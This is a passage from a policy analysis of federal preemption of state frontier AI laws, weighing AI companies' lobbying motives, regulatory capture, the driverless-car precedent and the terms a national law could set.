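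The industry has had more success with governors and the president. It lobbied to weaken the RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul insisted on a milder version before signing. The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' donations to Trump's inauguration gave them influence over policy. It is plausible that the lobbying and the donations both had an effect, but Hochul had her own reasons to match California, and Trump already opposed strict regulation. Lobbying probably works best on officials already inclined to agree.

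Money has also had less effect because the industry is divided. When tobacco companies fought local smoking rules, the health campaigners who opposed them had far less to spend. A member of Congress who supports strict AI rules can expect attacks from one well-funded network but help from another, and in New York the helping side spent almost twice as much. Bores still lost, but such help makes the threat of industry spending less frightening than it would be if every developer were on the same side.

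## How closely the AI case fits the pattern

AI developers disagree about preemption, and several have changed position since 2023, so OpenAI and Anthropic each need a separate assessment. A third can cover the companies and investors that sought relief from state laws while offering few or no federal duties in return, such as Google, Meta, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The table shows which motives best fit each company's or group's behavior on the five tests set out earlier.

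| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Seekers of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Safety or burdening rivals in 2023; blocking states or having one rule since 2024 | Mostly safety | Blocking states or having one rule |
| Floor or ceiling | Blocking states or having one rule | Unclear until November 2026; safety or burdening rivals since | Blocking states or having one rule |
| Strictness | Blocking states in 2025; unclear since | Safety in its public proposals, but not in its draft bill | Blocking states |
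| Which firms agree | Blocking states or having one rule | Safety or burdening rivals | Blocking states or having one rule |
| Conduct in the states | Having one rule | Safety or burdening rivals | Blocking states |

### Applying the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for regulation in 2023, before any state was close to passing a frontier law. OpenAI became interested in blocking state rules later, as SB 1047 neared passage in 2024 and hundreds of other state AI bills followed. Carmakers changed their position in the same way in the 1960s, once other states began to follow California. Anthropic's requests have tracked evidence of danger more closely. It asked for much stricter federal rules in June 2026, two months after announcing its Mythos model. Its draft bill came after all three state frontier laws, but Amodei says the company helped pass those laws, which it probably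 wouldn't have done if it feared them.

Most requests for preemption were for some kind of ceiling, which fits several motives. Anthropic's call in November 2026 for a law that is mainly a floor is better evidence of motive, because it suggests either concern for safety or a desire for an advantage over rivals.

OpenAI's voluntary partnership of 2025 and Andreessen Horowitz's plan were both far less strict than what a company seeking only uniformity would accept. Anthropic's draft bill is harder to place. Illinois has the strictest of the three state laws, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that companies there will pay their own auditors and that the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. Anthropic's draft had similar gaps, so its auditing requirements were weak compared with the FRONTIER Act's but not much weaker than Illinois's.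 The draft looks worse on stopping dangerous models, as its critics pointed out.

The FRONTIER Act would be a good test for the other companies. Its duties are generally stricter than those in the state laws it would displace, so a company that wants only a single rule should be willing to support it.

The pattern of alliances counts against the idea that the whole industry wants regulation to keep out competitors. On December 7, 2026, Amodei published a long defense of Anthropic's record, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) prints in full in Chinese. He recalls that every large AI company detested SB 1047, far more than they usually dislike legislation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. If strict rules mainly protected the largest companies,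 more of those companies should have supported them.

Anthropic may be an exception now, though it was a much smaller company in 2024. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company calling for a slower race is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of the social media users quoted in 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same post, think Anthropic's real aim is to hurt open-source competitors. Strict rules could do that, because regulators might treat open models more cautiously. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could therefore gain from strict rules, but this doesn't show that it supports them for that reason.

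OpenAI asked California to toughen its law but disagreed with Anthropic about the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months, as one would expect if it wants state laws to converge at a level it can accept. According to Amodei, Anthropic used the passage of SB 53 to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A company that mainly wanted uniformity would not encourage five more states to write their own rules. xAI has sued to overturn state laws, which is hard to explain except as a wish to block them.

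### Three verdicts

OpenAI's behavior from August 2024 through 2025 fits defensive preemption well. Its 2023 licensing proposal does not, and a desire for uniform rules explains its behavior in 2026 better than a desire for weak ones. That judgment could change once OpenAI says in detail what federal duties it would accept.

Anthropic fits the pattern poorly. Concern for safety and the desire for an advantage over rivals each explain most of what it has done, because either would lead a company to back strict rules that it can already meet. The draft bill fits neither motive very well, but it does fit fear of the federal government. The five tests left out that motive because it hardly arose in the older cases. Carmakers and chemical companies worried about costly standards, but no administration had blacklisted them or ordered one of their main products off the market without warning, as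 happened to Anthropic.

The companies and investors that sought relief fit the pattern most closely and in some ways go beyond it. Most industries in the older cases eventually offered Congress a federal rule, but the moratorium's supporters offered none. The food companies also offered none at first.

Their best defense is that they correctly predicted where state regulation was heading. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute in 2025 as saying that the real alternative to a federal transparency standard was "intrusive state regimes with audits, liability, and even criminal sanctions". Illinois has since required audits. Matthew Mittelsteadt, another critic of state regulation, told the magazine that fifty transparency laws might make models harder to understand. But he favored a national transparency law, which the moratorium did not include.

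The complaint about a patchwork is also selective. Boondoggle's *Beware Corporations Whining About a 'Patchwork of State Laws'* gives the example of noncompete agreements, which stop workers from moving to a competitor. When a federal agency tried to end most of them nationwide, companies and trade groups sued to keep the differing state rules. The newsletter is hostile to the industry, and the companies that sued were not necessarily the ones now lobbying on AI, but the example still shows that business tolerates a patchwork when the national rule would be stricter.

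### What a simple fit cannot explain

Some of the developers' behavior looks inconsistent with defensive preemption, although self-interest may still account for part of it.

The early calls for regulation are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. Congress was unlikely to create a licensing agency quickly, so a company could ask for one at little risk and look responsible. Licenses would also have been harder for new competitors to obtain. When the EU and California were ready to act, OpenAI lobbied to soften the EU's rules and opposed California's SB 1047, which makes these explanations more plausible. Anthropic's early request is more credible because the company later supported state laws that bound it.

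Support for SB 53 also proves little by itself. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework creates little work for those that already have one, and not much for the rest. Bullock notes that xAI complies with a bare-bones document that describes its precautions only in general terms. Developers may also support a mild law because it can prevent a tougher one.

Amodei says that Anthropic drafted a stronger version of SB 53, and that lawmakers weakened it so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. If so, Anthropic wanted a stronger bill than it got. Its support for stronger bills elsewhere is harder to explain by self-interest, unless it expected them to hurt its rivals more than Anthropic itself. Most of this evidence comes from Amodei, who was responding to an accusation that Anthropic's actions did not match its words.

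Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is the strongest evidence against a purely selfish account. By the logic of the worked example, a selfish firm should welcome a moratorium. A reputation for safety does have commercial value. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that competitors became interested in the practice once they heard this. But he also blames part of the government's hostility toward Anthropic on the company's fights over regulation, and a company thinking only of profit might have let others lead the opposition. Selfishness could still explain the choice if Anthropic expected state laws to burden its rivals more, or if it valued its reputation above its relations with Washington, but concern about the risks is a simpler explanation.

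### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Critics often say that AI companies are pursuing regulatory capture, but they mean different things by it. In the version that Stigler made famous, established firms seek strict rules that keep out competitors. R Street, a free-market think tank, adds the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from the bans. In AI, the worry is that safety advocates persuade the public that regulation is needed and large developers then shape the details to suit themselves.

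*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. This includes rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict. It excludes influence that improves a policy and bad policies that industry had no part in.

The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with experts in Europe or Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

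| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, while public debate had focused on large companies seeking strict ones. Most also thought capture had not happened yet. The push for a moratorium a year later closely matched their fear.

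The counts show which channels these experts noticed, not how much each one changed policy. Interviewees saw a list first, so they may have mentioned some channels they would not have thought of themselves. People inside the companies might have described the same events differently. The interviews also produced 14 goals for AI regulation, so experts who agree on the definition could still disagree about whether a given law goes against the public interest.

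Later work gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Thomas Metcalf, which argues that the risk is higher where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of these are true of frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that groups other than AI companies would also try to influence a central regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might want it to protect their jobs or businesses from AI.

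Amodei says he read public choice theory, the economics of political self-interest, to check whether the accusation was fair. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense. He is largely right about Stigler's version, at least for 2024. The largest companies fought SB 1047, and in 2025 several of them lobbied to stop states from regulating AI at all. Companies that wanted strict rules to protect them would not normally do that.

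His reply does not answer the broader version, and his own history partly supports it. He says that SB 1047 had almost no chance unless at least one large company stayed neutral, and that SB 53's drafters weakened the bill to win the same neutrality. If he is right, the large companies nearly had a veto over how strict California's law could be. The most plausible example of capture so far is the weakening of New York's RAISE Act after industry lobbying. But the governor had her own reasons for weakening it, and people who thought the original bill was too strict would consider the changes an improvement.

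Amodei also offers an example of how industry knowledge can improve a law. He argues that a government free to block models at will can turn out more lenient than one that must justify each decision in court, because nothing forces it to build a careful process. Having to persuade a judge might make regulators stricter, but the FDA can keep a new drug off the market without doing so, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can likewise refuse to license a reactor. Critics fault both agencies more often for excessive caution than for leniency, as Fu and Phillips-Robins note. Amodei's conclusion also suits Anthropic, which the government had recently forced to withdraw a model, and he concedes that the company is not free of bias. Officials who cannot check such claims themselves have to trust companies with a stake in the answer, so capture can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

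### Whether Congress usually preempts in these conditions

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins set out the conditions under which Congress has overridden state laws on new technologies. Congress has done so mainly to prevent conflicting laws, restrain an outlier state or make use of federal expertise. They thought broad preemption of state AI laws was probably unnecessary at the time, but more of their conditions hold now.

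| Condition | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Congress replaces the state rules with a federal one | Yes, in several proposals |
| Reformers and industry can make a bipartisan deal | Partly |
| Conflicting state laws have begun to multiply | The laws have multiplied, but they barely conflict |
| State rules are not yet entrenched | Yes, but less so each year |
| The market is truly national | Yes for developing models, less so for many uses of AI |
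| An outlier state may impose a flawed rule on everyone | Not at present |
| The subject needs federal expertise | Yes, for the most dangerous capabilities |

Conflict between state laws is still the weakest argument for preemption. In 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins called such conflict plausible but unrealized, and the state frontier laws passed since then resemble one another. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency rules in several places, describes the text of New York's law as nearly identical to California's.

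Rules on outside evaluation have begun to differ more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes four approaches that states adopted in 2026. Illinois will require audits. California created an official designation for evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five evaluators, and Virginia is studying whether the idea would work. A developer can comply with all four at once, but the rules could conflict if several states required evaluation and each accepted only evaluators it had approved.

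The outlier condition has become harder to meet. Colorado was the main candidate in 2025 but has since replaced its act with a milder one. Massachusetts could be the next candidate if it passes its proposal, but being the strictest state would not be enough. Besides being strict, Vermont's food labeling law faced expert criticism and seemed likely to spread.

The need for federal expertise has become much clearer. Bullock recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to handle such risks. This is a strong argument for a federal law but a weaker one for overriding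 the states, because a federal agency could test models for national security risks while Illinois continued to require audits.

The political conditions have changed most. Before the midterms, LawAI calculated that a Republican bill would need seven Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The two parties will still need each other in the new Congress, but Democrats can now ask for more in exchange for preemption, and the public may support them. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed AI development. Some Democrats already thought the Obernolte–Trahan draft gave away too much, and the party's AI commission in the House said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

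Together, the conditions favor a narrow law over a broad one. Bullock calls the narrow version "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports only where it sets strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. A law that also displaced state rules on chatbots or hiring would have much less support in the history, since states have traditionally governed many such fields and residents of different states may want different rules.

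### How much the older cases can prove

The cases in this history are too few and too different to yield a reliable rate of success or failure. The bank exemption came from a regulator, and the tobacco industry worked mostly through state legislatures, so neither shows how Congress behaves. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian developed their theory partly from the car industry, so that industry's early history is not an independent test of it.

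Books and articles also cover campaigns that changed the law more often than those that didn't. Suppose that 40 industries had asked Congress for preemption and 8 had received it. If historians wrote about seven of the successes and only one of the failures, the success rate in their work would be seven in eight, although the true rate was one in five. Privacy and climate legislation are useful cases partly because they failed, but they were large public fights. An industry that asked for a national standard, found no support and gave up would leave few records.

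The same bias affects judgments about motive. Historians know what tobacco companies wanted because lawsuits released their internal documents, and what Amazon wanted because reporters obtained its files. Few comparable records exist for AI developers. The leaked Anthropic bill shows what the company's staff wrote, but outsiders must rely largely on Amodei's account of why they wrote it. Fu and Phillips-Robins separately caution that their study describes what Congress has done and does not show that Congress was right.

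AI also differs from the older industries in ways that could change the outcome. Congress took 40 years to fix the chemicals law, while the main proposals on frontier AI changed almost completely in just over a year. What Congress did over decades may be a poor guide to what it would do after a serious AI incident.

National security gives the federal government reasons to act regardless of what the industry wants. The government buys AI systems, fears that other countries will overtake the United States in AI, and has already used existing powers to restrict a model. This makes some federal control more likely than it was for food labels or email. It also makes the outcome harder to predict, because an administration may prefer informal pressure to a law that limits its discretion.

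Finally, there are only a handful of frontier developers. They have backed opposing sides in the states and in elections, although in theory a small group should find it easier to lobby together. With so few firms, one chief executive's opinion can change what "the industry" appears to want. Within about two months, Anthropic went from circulating a bill with a ceiling to calling for what is mainly a floor, a shift that nothing in the older cases would have predicted.

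## What the history implies for AI safety

A national rule can protect people even if companies asked for it for selfish reasons. The carmakers wanted to stop other states from copying California, but the federal limits that followed made new cars much cleaner. A well-meaning company can also propose a weak rule. Anthropic has supported stricter state laws than its rivals have, yet its chief executive had to disown part of the bill that his staff gave Congress.

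Motives also change faster than statutes. OpenAI reversed its position on licensing within two years, while the chemicals law of 1976 stayed largely the same for forty. Members of Congress can read what a bill would do without having to guess what the company behind it wants. Knowing the motive still helps predict how the company will behave after the law passes. The main chemical trade group helped bring about the 2016 law and then challenged several of the rules EPA wrote under it. Legislators who expect such challenges can write an agency's powers so that they survive a lawsuit.

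### Six terms to check

Six terms seem to have done the most to determine how well earlier laws worked, and Congress can choose each of them separately.

A federal law should displace state rules only on subjects that it regulates itself. The 2016 chemicals law roughly does this, because a final EPA rule blocks states only for the uses and risks that EPA considered. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives the contrasting example of a law that sets safety duties for frontier developers but also overrides state rules on self-driving cars. The June 2026 draft had a smaller mismatch between what it regulated and what it overrode. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), it would have overridden part of a California law that makes large AI companies watermark the images, audio and video they generate. A federal agency would have developed voluntary standards instead.

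Even a clause that looks narrow can be hard to interpret. Bullock predicted that courts applying the June draft's ban on state regulation of model development would judge a state law by what it does, not by what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court had struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred the state from doing. By that reasoning, a state's child-safety rule for chatbots would be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) raises a similar objection, that developers do the core safety work before release.

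*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock kept leaving out the word "model". Only a few companies train frontier models, while many thousands build products on them, and those products can usually meet state rules with filters, age settings and human review. This argument is convincing for the Idaho chatbot law that the essay examines, but less so for a rule that filters cannot satisfy. Since two careful readers disagree this much about one clause, states and companies would probably spend years in court over it.

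A federal floor lets states add to a lax rule, as many did with medical records. Under a federal ceiling on AI rules, no state could require more frequent audits if annual ones proved inadequate. California's waiver for car emissions suggests a compromise, in which one state could set a stricter standard for developers and other states could copy it but not write their own.

Someone also needs the power to update the federal rule. The old chemicals law gave EPA that power but made it very hard to use. An AI law that fixed its tests and thresholds in the statute might miss dangers that appeared later. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the law's main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Deadlines help only if the agency has enough staff to meet them, and EPA did not have enough.

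Enforcement should not depend on one office or on people whom the industry pays. The nutrition labeling law let states sue when the FDA was busy. The regulator that exempted national banks from state lending laws was funded by those banks' fees. Under a weak AI law, developers would choose and pay the only outsiders who could inspect their models, and one federal office would decide whether to act on the inspectors' reports. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. Those reports could expose a problem, but Congress or the Commerce Department would have to fix it.

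A few words in a statute can determine whether lawsuits survive, as in *Riegel* and *Levine*. Under a weak AI law, a developer that followed its approved safety framework could escape liability for a danger it knew about but the framework didn't cover. Many bills try to prevent this by preserving "generally applicable" laws. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) found little case law on what that phrase would mean for AI and expected the question to take years to settle. Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty by naming negligence and product liability in the savings clause.

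If a preemption clause has an expiry date, its supporters must win a second vote to keep it. States may still not get their powers back, because Congress can renew the ban, as it did in 2003 with the limits on state credit-reporting laws. Without an expiry date, the ban in an AI law would last until both houses voted to lift it. The date should apply only to the preemption clause. If the federal duties ended on the same day, developers might face no rules while the states wrote new ones.

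### The cost of slow correction

Suppose Congress sets a ceiling that has a 40% chance of being too weak from the start, and nobody can correct it for a set number of years. The expected time under a rule that is too weak is that chance multiplied by the wait for a correction. If Congress can revise the ceiling after three years, the expected time is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 years. If revision takes forty years, as it did for chemicals, it is 16 years.

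| Chance that the ceiling is too weak | Expected deficient years if revised after 3 years | Expected deficient years if revised after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 4 |
| 3% | 0.09 | 1.2 |

Suppose a rule has a 40% chance of being too weak but is revised after three years. A rule that lasts forty years would need a 97% chance of being strong enough to do as well, and nobody can be that confident about AI.

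The example assumes that the revision succeeds. If each three-year review had an even chance of correcting the rule, the average wait would be six years and the expected time under a deficient rule would be 2.4 years, still far less than 16. The example also counts every year equally, although a weak rule would probably do more harm later, when models are more capable. The same arithmetic applies to a rule that is too strict, so developers also have a reason to want rules that Congress or an agency can revise.

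### The case for one national rule

One reason for a national rule is that the federal government has access to classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester may need to compare the model's answers with classified research. Expertise also takes years to build. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that thousands of scientists work at the FDA and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at power plants. Bullock argues that the government should start building similar capacity for AI now, because it can't build it in the few months after a crisis begins.

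State rules can also burden people in other states. In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, Castro compares AI to bicycles, noting that states make cyclists wear helmets but do not tell manufacturers how to design a bicycle. Glicksman and Levy start from a strong presumption in favor of state power, but would override that presumption where a state's incentives are distorted, as they can be when its laws burden outsiders.

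States can also have an incentive to regulate too little. If a model trained in California caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would probably live elsewhere, while California would bear much of the economic loss if its rules drove developers away. This is a reason for a federal minimum but not for a ceiling.

Castro also says fifty rulebooks would crush small and medium-sized companies, but he gives no estimate of the cost. The frontier laws mainly cover large developers, for which even a compliance cost of $5 million a year would be at most 1% of revenue.

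Some state laws may be bad. Castro worries that one state could dictate how chatbots everywhere talk about abortion or race, and that campaigners will take their most extreme proposals to the friendliest legislature. The first risk is real, though the First Amendment would block some of these laws. Industry seeks out friendly legislatures too, which is why tobacco companies moved their fight from town councils to state capitals. Congress can act quickly against a state law it opposes, as it did with Vermont's food-labeling law.

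### Did the lack of a driverless-car law cost lives?

*What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an R Street Institute essay by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, makes the most dramatic argument for a national rule. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal safety framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Neither became law, and more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths, but say that getting driverless cars onto the road sooner would have saved many lives.

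Driverless cars seem to be safer than human drivers in the places where they operate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis, which had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a later comparison covering 56.7 million miles, which found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) cautions that these services run only in limited areas, which makes them difficult to compare with ordinary driving.

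It is much less likely that the law's absence caused many deaths by 2024. Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* notes that no company was running a commercial driverless service in 2018, so the technology was not ready for wide use whatever Congress did. Federal standards did not stop most companies later either, because the standards assume a car has a steering wheel and pedals, and most driverless cars comply by keeping them. A manufacturer that wants to remove them can ask for an exemption covering up to 2,500 cars a year. The government had granted only one exemption by July 2025, which may reflect a slow process as well as low demand.

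Driverless cars have also driven too few miles to have prevented many deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Waymo's cars reached 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, and two or three deaths would be typical over that distance. To prevent even 1% of the 278,000 deaths, driverless cars would have had to replace about 230 billion miles of human driving without a fatal crash, more than a thousand times Waymo's total.

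Driverless cars have also spread quickly without a federal law. *BUILD America 250 Act*, an industry op-ed in the Washington Examiner from June 2026, puts their total across all companies at more than 360 million miles, 2.5 times the figure a year earlier.

Delay could still lead to more deaths later. If driverless cars eventually prevent 30,000 deaths a year, reaching that point a year late would mean 30,000 more deaths. A federal law would probably help most in cities that have resisted the cars, such as New York, and in trucking between states. But R Street's essay does not show how much sooner the cars would have spread if the bills had passed.

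The essay blames bad-faith arguments for the bills' failure, but the Eno Center for Transportation's account is more sympathetic to the opponents. The House passed its bill unanimously, but some senators thought the preemption language was too broad and wanted deadlines for new safety standards. Trial lawyers feared that companies would force injured people into private arbitration. The sponsors addressed several of these concerns in December 2018, when little time was left to pass a bill. Clearer terms at the start might have produced a law. A third version of the House bill, introduced in February 2026, would override state bans on driverless cars if the manufacturer prepares a documented case that they are safe. That version was not part of the House's main transport bill that year, according to Eno's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

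Driverless cars are a weak comparison for frontier AI. A city that refuses driverless cars keeps them off its streets, but no state frontier law stops a developer from releasing a model. Regulators can also compare driverless crashes with a long record of crashes by human drivers, whereas no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

### The case for keeping state power

Nobody can know in advance which government should regulate each part of a new technology. Bullock uses the history of electricity to show this. In the 1880s a power station could serve only customers within a few miles, so cities regulated it. Alternating current then carried power much farther. States began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress put interstate wholesale sales under a federal agency. If Congress had divided authority in 1890, it would have planned for an industry of local power stations that soon disappeared.

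State experiments with AI rules could be useful in the same way. Congress could see, for example, whether Illinois's required audits produce more honest reports than California's optional evaluations. But catastrophes are too rare for a comparison between states to show which approach prevents them.

State laws also provide protection if Congress fails to act. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms dealt with electricity costs. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate AI development but did not expect them to move quickly.

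The states also put pressure on Congress. Castro argues that they reduce it, because campaigners who can win in a friendly state have no reason to compromise in Washington. He is probably right that preemption would bring campaigners to negotiate, but developers would then have what they wanted and less reason to negotiate themselves, and it is usually easier to block a bill in Congress than to pass one. For instance, the ban on state labels for genetically modified food took effect years before the federal label became compulsory.

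Buzbee defends floors because they preserve overlapping authority, so a state regulator or a jury may notice what a federal agency missed. Suppose a federal regulator misses 20% of serious dangers and a state regulator misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10% of serious dangers will get past both. In practice, both would rely on much of the same information from developers, so their mistakes would overlap and the figure would be between 10% and 20%. Lawsuits would be a more independent check because they can uncover other evidence.

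The hedge protects only against rules that are too weak. If either government can impose a strict rule, having two of them makes an excessive rule more likely, so Buzbee's argument is strongest where weak rules do more lasting damage than strict ones. That is probably true of catastrophic AI risks, because a developer can release a delayed model later but cannot undo mass deaths. Castro and the R Street essay would answer that the United States may never recover a lead it loses to China. That is a serious objection to rules that would slow developers a lot, but audits and incident reports would barely slow them.

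### Preempting in steps

Bullock proposes a way to get the benefits of national rules without settling everything at once. Congress would first decide on a federal policy, then override the specific state laws that conflict with it, and revisit the question as AI changes. One of his models is the Airline Deregulation Act. Congress passed it after decades of experience with air travel, and it left alone state laws on subjects such as damaged luggage and airport zoning. Bullock accepts that Congress may sometimes want no regulation at all, as it largely did for airfares, provided it decides this deliberately and for a narrow subject. He also warns developers that a broad ban on state laws could backfire, because visible harm with no rules in place might lead to much harsher regulation.

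Bullock praises a plan by Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, that would combine federal transparency duties with a three-year ban on state laws covering algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. He likes the plan's precision but thinks the mental health category is too broad. He suggests that two years might be better than three, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote. The plan also seems to break Bullock's own rule about scope, since a federal duty to publish safety information does not replace a state law on pricing.

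The main objection to working in steps is that Congress may take only one. Bullock himself says passing legislation is harder than it has ever been. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption needs a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved, and such compromises are rare. If Congress will pass only one major AI law in the next decade, safety advocates might reasonably accept an imperfect ceiling to get a federal agency with the power to stop dangerous models.

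But a Congress that can pass only one law will also be unable to fix it later, so the best response is to write the steps into that law. Preemption on each subject could begin only when the agency issues a final rule on it, and end on a fixed date unless Congress votes to extend it. The chemicals law already works partly this way, except that even a lax federal rule blocks the states. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the federal rule to be at least as protective as the state rules it displaces. The riskiest arrangement is a broad ban on state laws now with a promise of federal rules later, because those rules would depend on a second vote that the industry would no longer need.

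### What Congress cannot override

Congress can displace the laws of American states but not those of foreign governments. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in Europe, wherever they are based, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that this raises costs for companies outside the Union. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Even if Congress displaced every state AI law, American developers would still have some safety duties and would still lack a single set of rules.

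Americans would get some of the benefit of Europe's rules, because developers often sell the same model in both places and a safety test done for Europe can reveal dangers that exist everywhere. But the incident reports go to European officials, who have no authority over what a company releases in the United States. A developer can also delay a product in Europe while selling it at home. European rules can change too. Castro observes that the European Union was already trying to undo parts of its AI law in 2025.
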